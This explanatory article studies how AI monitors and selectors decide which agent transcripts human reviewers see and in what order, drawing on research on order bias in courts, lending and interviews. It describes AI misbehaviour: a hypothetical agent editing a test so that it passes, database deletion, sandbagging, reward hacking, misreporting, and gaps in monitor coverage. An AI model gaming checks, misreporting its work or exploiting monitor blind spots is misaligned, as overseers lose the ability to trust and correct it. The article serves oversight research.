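# How AI-selected review order biases the humans overseeing AI outputs

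## How a model decides what human reviewers see

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose output is too large or too hard for them to check unaided. Much of it in practice works the same way: an AI system does the work, a second model reads the results and picks out a small part, and people judge that part. Here the *reviewer* is the person who judges, and the *selector* is the second model, which decides which cases the reviewer sees and in what order. The *review queue* is that ordered list, and a *verdict* is the reviewer's decision on one case, such as pass or fail, or a score.

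Studies of courts, lending and grading suggest that people who judge a series of cases do not judge each one entirely independently. If the same is true of people who review AI outputs, a model that chooses the review order can change their verdicts without hiding any outputs. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, so any estimate of the effect's size has to rely on studies from related fields. The selection systems are easier to describe, because some developers have published parts of theirs.

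### Why nobody reads everything

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in 2026 when it investigated a hacking incident involving a swarm of AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, and Hall and Thompson (2026) note in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that these often ran to millions of tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). If every transcript had only one million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and about 65,000 hours for all of them, more than thirty years of full-time work. The agents' message board added 1.2 million file fragments to this material.

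So METR had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. It warned afterwards that the agents' biases had probably influenced its impressions, and that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators were specialists and had access to the raw transcripts, but their view of the incident still depended largely on what a model brought to their attention.

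Computing power also limits how much a model can read. OpenAI said its new safety monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

### One case, from output to verdict

In a hypothetical case, a software company asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The agent edits the test instead of the faulty code and says so in its closing summary. The transcript of the run is the output. A monitoring model reads it and gives it a suspicion score of 72 out of 100. The company flags runs that score 60 or higher, so this one is flagged. Runs that score below 60 go into storage, and probably no person ever opens them.

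Of the day's 50,000 runs, 300 score above the threshold. Software ranks them by score, and the run with the edited test comes 41st. Two reviewers split the list, work from the top down, and finish 200 cases by evening. One of them reads the run with the edited test, weighs the agent's openness against what it did, and fails the run.

In an investigation, that verdict adds to the incident count and may lead the company to change something. In training, it becomes a label used to teach a later model what earns a reward. The consequences can be large. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed and that turned up during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests from what it had learned.

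The selector in the invented company affects human review in three ways. Its scores determine which cases enter the queue, its ranking determines their order, and both, together with the staff's working hours, determine where review stops. (Computer scientists study how to choose which cases a model should hand to a person under the name *learning to defer*.) If the staff have time for 200 cases, they won't see the run in position 201, just as they won't see a run with a score of 10. So whenever the queue is too long to finish in the working day, the ranking also determines which cases people see.

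Lowering the threshold catches more bad behaviour but also sends reviewers many more innocent cases. Hall and Thompson measured this trade-off on transcripts that METR's staff had labelled by hand. With false alarms allowed on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the strongest AI auditors caught nearly all the *reward hacking*, where an agent cheats on the task that measures it, and around 80% of the *sandbagging*, where an agent hides what it can do. Catching the rest meant accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but do not look feasible where somebody has to catch nearly every instance.

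### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

The invented company's review process resembles offline monitoring as described in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Models called monitors read transcripts after an agent has acted and flag the suspicious ones. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is a real concern and choose a response. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their own offline monitoring.

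OpenAI uses a model to monitor its staff's coding agents, as Tarre (2026) reported in March 2026 in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, and had access to the full record of each session: the messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it assigned a category and a severity level, and it alerted OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams to suspicious cases. People saw only the interactions that looked problematic. OpenAI defended this partly as a way to protect its employees' privacy, and Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, adds that the design was meant to limit the volume of human review.

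Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of runs and sent people about 1,000 conversations that had set off a moderate-severity alert. That is about seven a day, and at most about one for every ten thousand runs. Many of these conversations came from OpenAI's own staff deliberately provoking the agents to test the system. No real conversation reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming.

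Two other figures help show what that fraction leaves out. Shapiro reports that OpenAI described three kinds of misbehaviour as common, including agents misreporting what they had done, and that "common" meant under 1% of traffic, or fewer than 100,000 runs in every ten million. If the true rate were a tenth of that ceiling, such runs would still outnumber the moderate alerts ten to one, so the monitor presumably detected many of them and graded them too mild for a moderate alert. OpenAI also put the share of traffic outside the monitor's coverage at less than 0.1%, which could be as many as 10,000 runs in every ten million.

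OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor selected well was that it had flagged every interaction employees reported on their own, along with others they had missed. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. I think GovAI is right, and OpenAI conceded that it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed in ordinary traffic.

Hall and Thompson's catch rates can't be used to estimate the share of real problems caught by a system that sends people 1,000 cases from ten million runs. Their rates assume a 5% false-alarm rate, which would produce about 500,000 false alarms on that many runs. A system that sends only 1,000 cases uses a far stricter threshold and could catch a much smaller share of the real problems.

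Human reviewers may not see every transcript that a monitor flags. Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take, and reports how often the monitors flag them. GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone opens it, and that Anthropic does not report how many reach a reviewer. GovAI wants companies to publish that number, along with the share of those transcripts that reviewers then escalate. An effect of review order on human judgement would show up in the escalation share, but only if the company also recorded each transcript's position in the queue.

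By October 2026 OpenAI's pipeline had grown longer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. It also lists audits of current internal traffic as a check on the system. Each added layer is another place where a case can drop out. The later layers probably also affect how the remaining cases look to human reviewers, since a person who opens a case after an automated investigation is likely to start from its findings.

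Tarre's account includes severity levels but no rule for which alert people open first. At seven alerts a day, the order may hardly matter. It would matter more if alerts came in bursts, or if a team saved them up and reviewed them in one sitting.

Selectors are also used outside incident monitoring. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth using in safety evaluations. In separate work, OpenAI uses reasoning models to search real conversations for user reactions that suggest the model failed the user.

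### SOLiD, where the verdicts train a model

OpenAI's pipeline uses the verdicts for investigations, while SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors) uses them for training. Cundy and Gleave introduced SOLiD in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). SOLiD is a form of preference learning, in which a labeller compares two answers to the same question and a model learns from many such comparisons. A cheap labeller may believe a plausible lie, and an expert costs too much to check every answer, so SOLiD tries to have the expert check the answers where lies are likely.

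The developer first trains a lie detector on a small set of answers already marked truthful or deceptive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) uses a simple detector, a logistic regression that turns the activations in a model's middle layer into a score between 0 and 1. Answers that score above a threshold go to the expert, and the rest go to the cheap labeller. The developer then uses the resulting preferences to train a reward model, which predicts what labellers like. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the final model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

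Both labellers in these experiments were simulations. Each answer gets a number *R*, and the chance that the truthful answer beats the deceptive one is

P(truth wins) = exp(*R*_truth) / (exp(*R*_truth) + exp(*R*_lie)).

A truthful answer always has *R* = 1. A lie has *R* = 2 if the detector lets it pass and *R* = −1 if the detector flags it. By the formula, an unflagged lie beats the truth about 73% of the time and a flagged one about 12%. This difference of about 61 percentage points comes entirely from where the selector sends the lie. The gap is assumed in the simulation, not measured in real labellers, but it shows how much routing can matter when one reviewer is gullible and the other is not.

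With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) to 14% for one with 405 billion. These figures are the share of the finished model's own answers that were deceptive and got past the detector. The 99% catch rate applies to lies written in advance, whereas training had changed how the finished model answers. The downward trend held in a second model family, Qwen, though Hollinsworth and colleagues found it noisier at lower catch rates.

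The method is much more fragile when the detector has learned from the wrong material. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the detector to catch 90% of lies and counted how many honest answers it flagged by mistake:

| Detector's training data | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| A different dataset | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

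With the mismatched detectors, the number of honest answers sent to the expert by mistake would rise from 19 to between 430 and 670 for every 1,000 honest answers from Qwen. These detectors did no worse on undetected deception, but they ruined the saving in expert time and changed the mix of cases the expert sees. The data pair every honest answer with a lie, so about 900 flagged lies would arrive alongside those honest answers, and the honest share of the expert's cases would rise from about 2% to between 32% and 43%. If fewer than half of the answers were lies, that share would be higher still. The mix does not affect the simulated expert, but a human expert might become careless or too quick to see lies, which the experiment could not test.

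The SOLiD study could not have found an effect of order, because SOLiD sorts answers into two groups without ranking them, and its simulated labellers judge each pair with no memory of the previous one. One variant, SOLiD-Defer, drops the expert and penalises every flagged answer, so the selector's score alone determines the verdict. This variant performed about as well as the full method when false alarms were rare.

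### Selection effects and order effects

A *selection effect* is a change in verdicts or conclusions that comes from which cases the reviewer sees. An *order effect* is narrower. Take a fixed set of cases, one case *c* in that set, and one possible verdict, say "fail". The order effect on *c* is

P(reviewer fails *c* | order 1) − P(reviewer fails *c* | order 2),

where both orders contain exactly the same cases and the instructions and the kind of reviewer stay the same. The result is in percentage points.

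In this example, the selector shows every reviewer the same four runs and changes only their order. In run A, an agent deletes a customer database. Run B is the edited test described earlier, which reasonable people could pass or fail. Runs C and D are routine repairs with nothing wrong in them. Suppose reviewers who see A, B, C, D fail run B 40% of the time, because an edited test looks minor after a deleted database, and reviewers who see C, D, B, A fail it 60% of the time. The order effect on B is then 40 − 60 = −20 percentage points.

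Now suppose that order has no effect on the reviewer, who always fails A and B and always passes C and D, and that the selector forwards only two of the four runs. A reviewer who gets A and B finds misbehaviour in every run and may conclude that the agents are out of control. One who gets C and D finds none. By the reviewer's own standard, half of the four runs show misbehaviour, so the selection alone causes the difference. Whether a reviewer who knows how the selector works can correct for this is a question about inference from a selected sample, not about how order affects judgement.

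Order effects and selection effects can look alike in data. If one group of reviewers sees A then B, and another sees C then B, their verdicts on B may differ because of the case they saw first, just as a deleted database makes an edited test look minor. But the two groups saw different sets of cases, so under the definitions here this is a selection effect. The distinction matters in practice because shuffling the queue can deal with an unfair order but not with a case that never entered the queue.

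Order effects are also hard to detect in a working pipeline. A reviewer can judge run B for the first time only once, so the two probabilities have to be estimated from different people or from many similar cases. A company's ordinary logs will not provide these estimates. In a queue sorted from most to least severe, reviewers will pass more cases towards the end because those cases are milder, and the log would look the same if the reviewers had also grown more lenient. Separating the two effects requires an order set by chance, either because an experimenter randomizes it or because an office takes cases roughly as they arrive.

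## When a verdict leans against the one before it

US immigration courts take asylum cases roughly in the order they arrive, so their records can show whether one decision affects the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, examined about 150,000 of these decisions and found that judges were slightly less likely to grant asylum just after granting it to someone else. They found the same pattern among bank loan officers in India. Statisticians call this pattern *negative autocorrelation*, which here means that a yes is less likely after another yes than after a no, whatever the merits of the cases.

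If people who review AI outputs behave this way, they judge an output too leniently after failing the previous one and too harshly after passing the previous one. How far this applies to them depends partly on why the judges and loan officers showed this bias.

### Before or after the reviewer opens the case

Two biases could produce this pattern. In a *contrast effect*, a case looks better after a bad one and worse after a good one, as the edited test did after the deleted database. The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that a streak of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely next. After a fair coin lands heads four times, for example, someone may feel that tails is due, although the chance is still one half. A reviewer with this bias who has just failed a case starts the next one expecting it to be fine.

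The gambler's fallacy changes what reviewers expect before they see a case, while contrast changes how the case looks once they see it. Either one makes reviewers more likely to pass the edited test when it comes after the deleted database. Chen and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations because a record of verdicts contains only the result. They add that the two may also blend, since a judge who expects a weak case may then perceive it as weak. An experimenter could separate them better by asking reviewers for a forecast before each case. The forecasts would show a gambler's fallacy but not a pure contrast effect.

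### Close cases and clear ones

One verdict can shift what a reviewer expects of the next case, though this shift cannot change every verdict. Chen and colleagues adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which a person imagines that cases are drawn from a small urn and not put back. Suppose a reviewer thinks half of all agent runs deserve to fail, and imagines an urn of ten runs, five of them bad. After failing one run, the reviewer thinks four of the remaining nine are bad, and so expects the next run to be bad with a 44% chance. After passing one, the reviewer thinks five of the nine are bad, which raises the chance to 56%. If the runs arrive at random, the correct figure is 50% in both cases.

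The reviewer then reads the run and combines the expectation with the evidence:

odds that the run is bad = odds expected beforehand × strength of the evidence.

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear in a bad run than in a good one. Suppose the edited test, which the agent openly admitted, has a strength of 1, so it points neither way. The reviewer's belief that the run is bad then stays at 44% or 56%, depending on the review order, and a reviewer who fails anything above 50% passes the run in one order and fails it in the other. If the deleted database has a strength of 50, the belief rises to about 97.6% or 98.4%, and the run fails in both orders.

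In this example, the previous verdict can change the next one only when the strength of the evidence is between 0.8 and 1.25. Two identical verdicts in a row widen that range to between 0.6 and 1.67, because they make the imaginary urn more lopsided. If the urn holds a thousand runs, the range almost disappears. Similarly, a contrast effect that makes an edit look somewhat less serious can change the verdict only if the edit was already near the reviewer's standard.

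Baseball umpires fit the prediction. After calling a strike (a pitch through the zone where the batter should be able to hit it), they were 3.5 percentage points less likely to call the next pitch a strike if it passed within 1.5 inches of the zone's edge, but only 0.2 points less likely if the right call was obvious.

### Asylum judges

The court records cover 357 judges in 45 courts from 1985 to 2013. Each court assigns incoming cases to its judges at random, and each judge hears them in order of arrival. A war that sends many people with strong claims would therefore affect every judge in the court and make neighbouring cases more alike. Successive decisions should then agree more often, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite. They also adjusted for factors including the recent grant rates of other judges in the same court, the judge's own last five decisions, and the applicant's nationality.

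They then narrowed the sample step by step. The intervals below come from their standard errors.

| Decisions included | Number | Fall in the chance of a grant after a grant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,357 | 0.5 points | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Leaving out extreme judges | 80,733 | 1.1 points | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| Also requiring the previous case to be on the same day | 36,389 | 1.6 points | 0.3 to 2.8 |
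| Also requiring the previous case to be of the same type | 23,990 | 3.3 points | 1.7 to 4.8 |

An extreme judge here is one who grants fewer than 20% or more than 80% of applications for a given nationality and case type. The case type depends on whether the applicant came forward voluntarily or applied after the government had caught them.

The 3.3-point figure gets most of the attention, but it describes only 16% of the decisions. For the average decision, the estimate is half a point and not clearly different from zero. Narrowing the sample does follow the theory, since judges with moderate grant rates probably have more close cases, and a recent, similar case is easier to compare with. Within the smallest sample, the effect was also larger where expected. Judges who granted between 30% and 70% of comparable cases were about 7 points less likely to grant after a grant, while the remaining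 judges showed no effect. The grant rate fell by about 6 points after a grant when both applicants came from the same country, and by about 2 points when they came from different countries.

Compared with judges who had just denied two cases in a row, judges who had just granted two were 5.5 points less likely to grant the next one, and those who had denied one and then granted one were 3.7 points less likely. After a grant and then a denial, the difference was only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. So the latest decision mattered most. Chen and colleagues could not show that a second grant added to the effect of the first, because the gap between 5.5 and 3.7 could also be chance.

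### From percentage points to reversed decisions

The fall of 3.3 percentage points is the difference between the chance of a grant after a grant and the chance of a grant after a denial. It does not mean that 3.3% of decisions came out differently. To estimate the share of decisions reversed, Chen and colleagues assume that judges would grant the same overall share of cases without the bias.

Call that share *a* and the size of the gap *b*. After a denial, the chance of a grant is too high by *b* × *a*. After a grant, it is too low by *b* × (1 − *a*). The two errors add up to *b*, as they should. A share (1 − *a*) of cases follows a denial and a share *a* follows a grant, so

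share reversed = (1 − *a*) × *ba* + *a* × *b*(1 − *a*) = 2*ba*(1 − *a*).

When judges grant half their cases, the share reversed is half the gap. That share shrinks as the grant rate approaches 0% or 100%, because a judge who almost always denies has few grants to react to.

For the smallest asylum sample, Chen and colleagues put the share at 1.6%, which implies that judges in this sample granted between 40% and 50% of cases, well above the 29% across all cases. They also describe the 5.5-point fall in the grant rate after two grants as a 19% reduction, which they get by dividing 5.5 by the overall rate of 29%. If the grant rate in the streak sample was also between 40% and 50%, the reduction was more like 11% to 14%.

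The same formula gives a rough estimate for the software company whose reviewers get through 200 cases a day. If they leaned by 3.3 points and failed half of the cases, about three verdicts a day would depend on the previous verdict. If they failed only 10%, about one would. Both estimates assume that reviewers of agent transcripts lean as much as asylum judges do on similar cases.

### Loan officers in India

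Court records don't show which asylum decisions were wrong. The loan data allow that check, because the experimenters knew which loans had performed. The economists Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited 188 working loan officers and gave them real applications that Indian banks had already processed. In each session, an officer saw six files on a screen, in random order, and approved or rejected each one. The experimenters told the officers that their decisions would affect their own pay but no actual borrower.

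Each session also had a randomly assigned payment scheme. Under the flat scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for any approval and nothing for a rejection. A stronger scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for any rejection. The strongest paid 50 for approving a good loan and deducted 100 for approving a bad one.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the results. Under flat pay, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a file if they had just approved one, enough to reverse 2.6% of decisions. Under the two schemes with stronger incentives, the effect was close to zero. The effects were larger among moderate officers, who approved between 30% and 70% of files in their other sessions. After approving a file, they were 23 points less likely to approve the next one under flat pay, enough to reverse 9% of their decisions, and about 5 points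 less likely under each of the stronger schemes, though the result for the strongest scheme could be due to chance. Moderate officers probably differed from the rest partly because some of the others approved nearly everything to save effort.

The 23-point estimate is the most striking in the study and one of the least certain. It is based on decisions by moderate officers, who made about a quarter of the decisions in the 222 flat-pay sessions. Excluding the first file of each session, which has no predecessor, leaves roughly 280 of their decisions, and the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 35 points.

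Some reversals must also have corrected mistakes, because under flat pay the officers classified only 66% of files correctly. Chen and colleagues give a second formula that allows for this. If the moderate officers were as accurate as the others, reversing 9% of decisions would lower accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. Reviewers of AI outputs who are often unsure would presumably lose less accuracy from each reversal than reviewers who are usually right, but they would also have more close cases to reverse.

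One awkward feature of the design is that Cole, Kanz and Klapper tried to put exactly four good loans and two bad ones into every session, and 85% of the sessions ended up that way. An officer who had worked this out would have been right to expect a bad loan after a good one, just as if the files came from Rabin's urn. Chen and colleagues reply that the experimenters had told officers the files came at random from a large pool. They also argue that officers who had spotted the balance would have used it most when accuracy paid best, whereas the lean almost vanished under the strongest incentives. I don't find the second argument decisive, because officers with more money at stake may have read the files more carefully, and careful reading reduces the weight of any prior expectation, correct or mistaken.

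### Quotas, learning and the wish to seem fair

Judges and loan officers might also alternate for reasons other than contrast or a mistake about chance. A judge with a private quota of, say, three grants a week would become stricter after each one. But under a quota, only the number of recent grants should matter, not their order. Judges were less likely to grant after a denial followed by a grant than after a grant followed by a denial, even though both sequences use up the same amount of the quota.

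The loan officers' decisions do not pass this test. Compared with two rejections, approving a file and then rejecting one lowered the chance of approving the next by 7 percentage points, while rejecting and then approving lowered it by only 3. A gambler's fallacy that gives most weight to the latest file predicts a larger drop after the approval. Among moderate officers, the two figures were much closer. The experimenters had also told the officers that about two-thirds of the pool were good loans, so some may well have aimed for four approvals out of six. Chen and colleagues argue that people aiming for such a target should try harder to hit it when they are paid for accuracy, but more careful reading could also explain the effect of accuracy pay.

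Learning is a less plausible explanation. A judge unsure where to set the standard might raise it after noticing too many approvals, but that judge would look at the whole recent record. The judges reacted to their latest decision even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the last five. Half of the judges also had eight or more years of experience, so one more case can't have taught them much about where the standard lay.

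A judge may also worry about seeming soft to others who believe in streaks, or may dislike refusing two people in a row. These motives remain possible in the courts but fit the loan experiment badly, because nobody outside it would learn the order of an officer's decisions and no applicant stood to gain or lose. If a company tracks how often each reviewer rejects a case, its reviewers could also worry about appearances, since an unusual streak would show up in the company's data.

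The remaining explanation is contrast, and testing it depends on measuring the previous case's quality. If contrast causes the lean, approval of an excellent case should hurt the next case more than approval of a barely adequate one. Chen and colleagues found no such difference for judges or loan officers. In slides also titled *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) listed contrast among the less likely explanations. In the 2016 paper they were more cautious, saying they could not rule it out, partly because they had only rough measures of quality. For asylum cases, they had to predict quality from the applicant's characteristics.

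### Job interviews and the case for contrast

Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, had a better measure of candidate quality. They studied about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 at a consulting company, where candidates' time slots were close to random. Three evaluators assessed each candidate independently, so the researchers could use the average of two ratings as a proxy for the candidate's quality when analysing the third. They preregistered their main analysis of the grant data, which left them less freedom to search for a sample with a large effect.

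In the grant programme, where 37% of votes were yes, a yes for one candidate lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by 6 percentage points. At the company, where 31% of votes were yes, the drop was 13 points. By the formula above, that amounts to reversing about 3% of votes in the grant programme and 6% at the company. Better candidates elsewhere in the sequence also lowered a candidate's rating, but the one immediately before had about three times the influence of the average other candidate. The effect persisted in the final decisions, even though a committee combined three assessments and grant evaluators could revise their ratings after seeing everyone.

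Radbruch and Schiprowski favour a contrast explanation, in which evaluators compare each candidate to the ones who come most easily to mind. The previous candidate had more influence when the two shared characteristics such as gender or field of study. A candidate seen a given number of minutes earlier had less influence if another interview had taken place in between. When they split quality into separate dimensions, a predecessor who was strong on one dimension hurt the next candidate's assessment most on that same dimension. A simple gambler's fallacy, the belief that good candidates don't come in streaks, seems unlikely to produce all of these patterns, though Radbruch and Schiprowski allow that a more complicated version could explain some of them.

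The gambler's fallacy seems real in the laboratory. In *Replication Report*, van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which people watched sequences of coloured balls and predicted the next one. The original researchers had found the fallacy when people named a colour, but no robust sign of it when people gave probabilities for balls drawn independently. In the reanalysis, the fallacy also appeared in the probabilities, and it grew with the length of the streak. Asking reviewers for a probability instead of a pass or fail may therefore not protect them, although predicting a ball is a much simpler task than judging a transcript.

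For reviewing AI outputs, I would put more weight on contrast. The interview study is larger than the loan experiment and measures the previous case's quality better than the asylum data does. Assessing a candidate against loose criteria is also closer to judging an agent's conduct than calling a coin toss is.

### Incentives, time and experience

Paying for accuracy is the best-supported way to weaken the tendency to lean against the previous verdict, because loan officers were randomly assigned to pay schemes. Among moderate officers, it cut the effect from 23 points to about 5. But paying for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer, and in scalable oversight often nobody does.

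Loan officers who spent longer on a file also leaned less against their previous verdict. Chen and colleagues' fitted line puts the effect at about 13 points for a file read in one minute, 7 points for two minutes, and zero by about four and a half. The study didn't assign reading times, so the officers who read longer may have differed in other ways. At 100 cases each in an eight-hour day, the software company's two reviewers would have just under five minutes per case. That is slightly longer than the time at which the loan officers' effect reached zero, but the effect may persist for the reviewers because five minutes covers much less of a long agent transcript than of a loan file.

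The studies disagree about whether experience reduces the bias. Asylum judges with less than eight years on the bench leaned against their previous decision by 4.8 points and the others by 1.6, and individual judges leaned less as they gained experience. Chen and colleagues point out that experienced judges may believe in streaks as much as ever but read the evidence better, so the belief affects their decisions less. Radbruch and Schiprowski found no benefit from experience at earlier workshops or interview days, or from additional interviewer training. Experience may help only after years of full-time practice, and many of the grant evaluators took part only once every year or two. A company should probably not assume that a few months of reviewing transcripts will remove the bias.

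In both studies, the effect weakened as the time between cases grew. Among asylum judges, it was about twice as large when the previous case was on the same day rather than the day before. In the grant programme, it fell by roughly half when interviews were at least an hour apart, and almost disappeared overnight. It also shrank over a sequence of twelve interviews, from about 10 points in the second and third to 3 points in the last three. This suggests that a reviewer deep into a long queue may react less to the previous case than one who has just started, though no one has followed the effect over a hundred cases.

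### Evidence against a general rule

*Hungry Professors?* (Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues, 2024) did not find the same pattern in over 14,000 oral exams at the law school in Lausanne. The administration set the exam times almost at random, and 76 professors gave grades from 1 to 6 in steps of a quarter. After the analysis adjusted for differences between students, professors, exams and dates, a rise of one full grade in the average of the previous three students went with a rise of about 0.05 in the next student's grade. Bergonzoli and colleagues advise caution in generalising from the earlier studies to policy.

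Their result counts against the claim that people who judge in sequence always lean against the last case, but it doesn't show that the asylum and interview findings are wrong. The findings may differ because a law exam has a syllabus and fairly settled answers, and so perhaps fewer close calls than an asylum hearing, or because grading in quarter steps leaves room for small adjustments that a yes-or-no decision doesn't. Both explanations are guesses. Reviewing AI outputs could resemble either setting, depending on whether the reviewer checks an answer against a known solution or decides how bad an agent's behaviour was.

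Statistical artefacts are another reason for care, especially when looking for the lean in a company's own review logs. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that a common way of measuring what happens after a streak is biased in short sequences. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times, records the share of heads among the flips that come right after a head, and repeats this many times, skipping the rounds where no flip follows a head. The average share is 5/12, or about 42%, even though every flip has a 50% chance of heads. An analyst who calculated this kind of share for each short review session and then averaged across sessions would see reviewers avoiding streaks even if they weren't. Chen and colleagues guarded against a related problem by leaving the current decision out of each person's average, so that problem should have little effect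 on their estimates.

Asylum records have also misled researchers. Heyes and Saberian reported that immigration judges grant less asylum on hot days, but Spamann did not find the effect after correcting errors in their work and enlarging the sample. Roodman (2025) reviews the dispute in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*. The dispute isn't about case order, but it is a reason to trust the small asylum estimates more where results from other settings match them. The interview results do, but the Lausanne exam results don't. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) cites studies of sports competitions and the *Idol* singing contests in which judges sometimes leaned away from earlier performances and sometimes towards them.

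## When a verdict follows the one before it

The law professors in Lausanne gave slightly higher marks after giving high marks to earlier students. Psychologists call this shift towards an earlier case or verdict *assimilation*, and a shift away from it contrast. A well-known form of assimilation is *anchoring*, in which someone who has to name a number starts from one already in mind and doesn't adjust far enough, even if the starting number is irrelevant.

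Suppose a judge has just sent a murderer to prison for forty years and must now sentence a burglar. The burglary may seem mild next to the murder, so the sentence comes out short. Or the forty years may still be in the judge's mind, so the sentence comes out long. A reviewer who opens the edited test after the deleted database is in the same position. If the reviewer scores each run for severity out of 100, a simple way to write both possibilities is

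score given = score alone + *k* × (previous score − score alone).

Suppose the edited test would score 50 on its own, the deleted database scored 95, and the reviewer fails anything above 50. With assimilation (*k* = 0.1), the edited test scores 54.5 and fails. With contrast (*k* = −0.1), it scores 45.5 and passes.

### Judges after a murder case

*Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) looked for this effect in 117,915 felony sentences that 56 judges handed down in Cook County, Illinois, between March 2011 and December 2022. Srinivasan identified each first-degree murder sentence by a judge who had not sentenced another murderer in the previous 100 days. He then compared that judge's other sentences, before and after, with those of judges in the same courthouse who sentenced no murderers in that period. He adjusted for the judge, the original charge, and the defendant's race, sex and age.

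Before the murder sentencing, the two groups' sentences differed by less than five days on average. In the ten days after it, the judges who had sentenced a murderer gave sentences 97 days longer, or 13% of the average sentence of 756 days. Probation counts as zero days, so part of the increase may come from defendants who would otherwise have got probation instead of prison. The effect seemed to fade over about 40 days. About 6% of defendants came before a judge who had sentenced a murderer in the previous ten days.

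A shift of 97 days corresponds to a very small *k* in the formula above. First-degree murder carries at least 20 years in Illinois, so the average sentence moved at most 1.5% of the way towards the murderer's. An extreme case can therefore shift later verdicts noticeably even if reviewers give it almost no weight.

The effect was larger for defendants who resembled the murderer. It was 186 days larger for defendants of the murderer's race than for others. More than half of defendants probably shared the murderer's race, since Black people made up about 71% of defendants and 76% of convicted murderers. With an average effect of 97 days, this implies an effect of about zero for the others, although Srinivasan describes the effect as roughly double for those of the same race. The effect was also 211 days larger for serious felonies, but that estimate is less certain. It is weaker evidence about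 resemblance too, because serious felonies carry longer sentences, so the same percentage increase adds more days.

Srinivasan's main worry is that judges might put off their worst cases until a murder case is over. Serious felonies made up slightly more of their work in the ten days afterwards. He adjusts for the class of the charge, but the cases within a class could still have been worse. He also calculates his margins of error as if every sentence were independent, which may make the results look more precise than they are if something else affected all of a judge's sentences in the same week. *Judicial Scarring* is a working paper last revised in February 2023, and no later version seems to have appeared.

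Even if the 97-day figure is right, it may not come from anchoring on a number. A murder case also involves hearings, evidence and often a trial, and it could leave a judge angry, frightened or convinced that violent crime is rising. Srinivasan calls the effect "anchoring-like" for this reason. He also measures the effect over ten days, not on the very next case, so a judge could be lenient at first and harsh later and still fit his result.

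### Juries at the Old Bailey

Juries in eighteenth-century London also followed their earlier verdicts. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2019) studied more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where each jury decided a series of trials. Their article *Jury verdicts*, in Microeconomic Insights, reports that juries convicted 69% of defendants when their previous verdict was a conviction and 59% when it was an acquittal.

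Part of that gap exists because some juries convicted more often than others. Bindler and Hjalmarsson adjust for this in two ways, one likely to overstate the effect and one likely to understate it, and estimate that a guilty verdict raised the chance of the next verdict being guilty by 6.7% to 14.1%. If these percentages are relative to the overall conviction rate of 63%, the increase is about 4 to 9 percentage points. An effect of that size would reverse 2% to 4% of verdicts, by the formula used for the asylum judges.

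This result depends more on random case order than the asylum result does, because hearing similar cases together would hide a contrast effect but exaggerate assimilation. Bindler and Hjalmarsson checked for unusual runs of cases with the same offence, sex of defendant or eligibility for the death penalty, and found none for the vast majority of juries. Consecutive cases could still have been alike in ways the court's records don't show.

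### Experiments that point both ways

Laboratory studies let researchers control the order of cases, but their results conflict. Srinivasan considers Pepitone and DiNubile's 1976 experiment the closest to his own setting, and he reports that it found an effect in the opposite direction, towards contrast. Johnson (1977), in *Effect of the Severity of Crime, Attractiveness of the Defendant*, gave 128 students murder and assault cases in pairs and found no contrast in how severely they judged the crimes.

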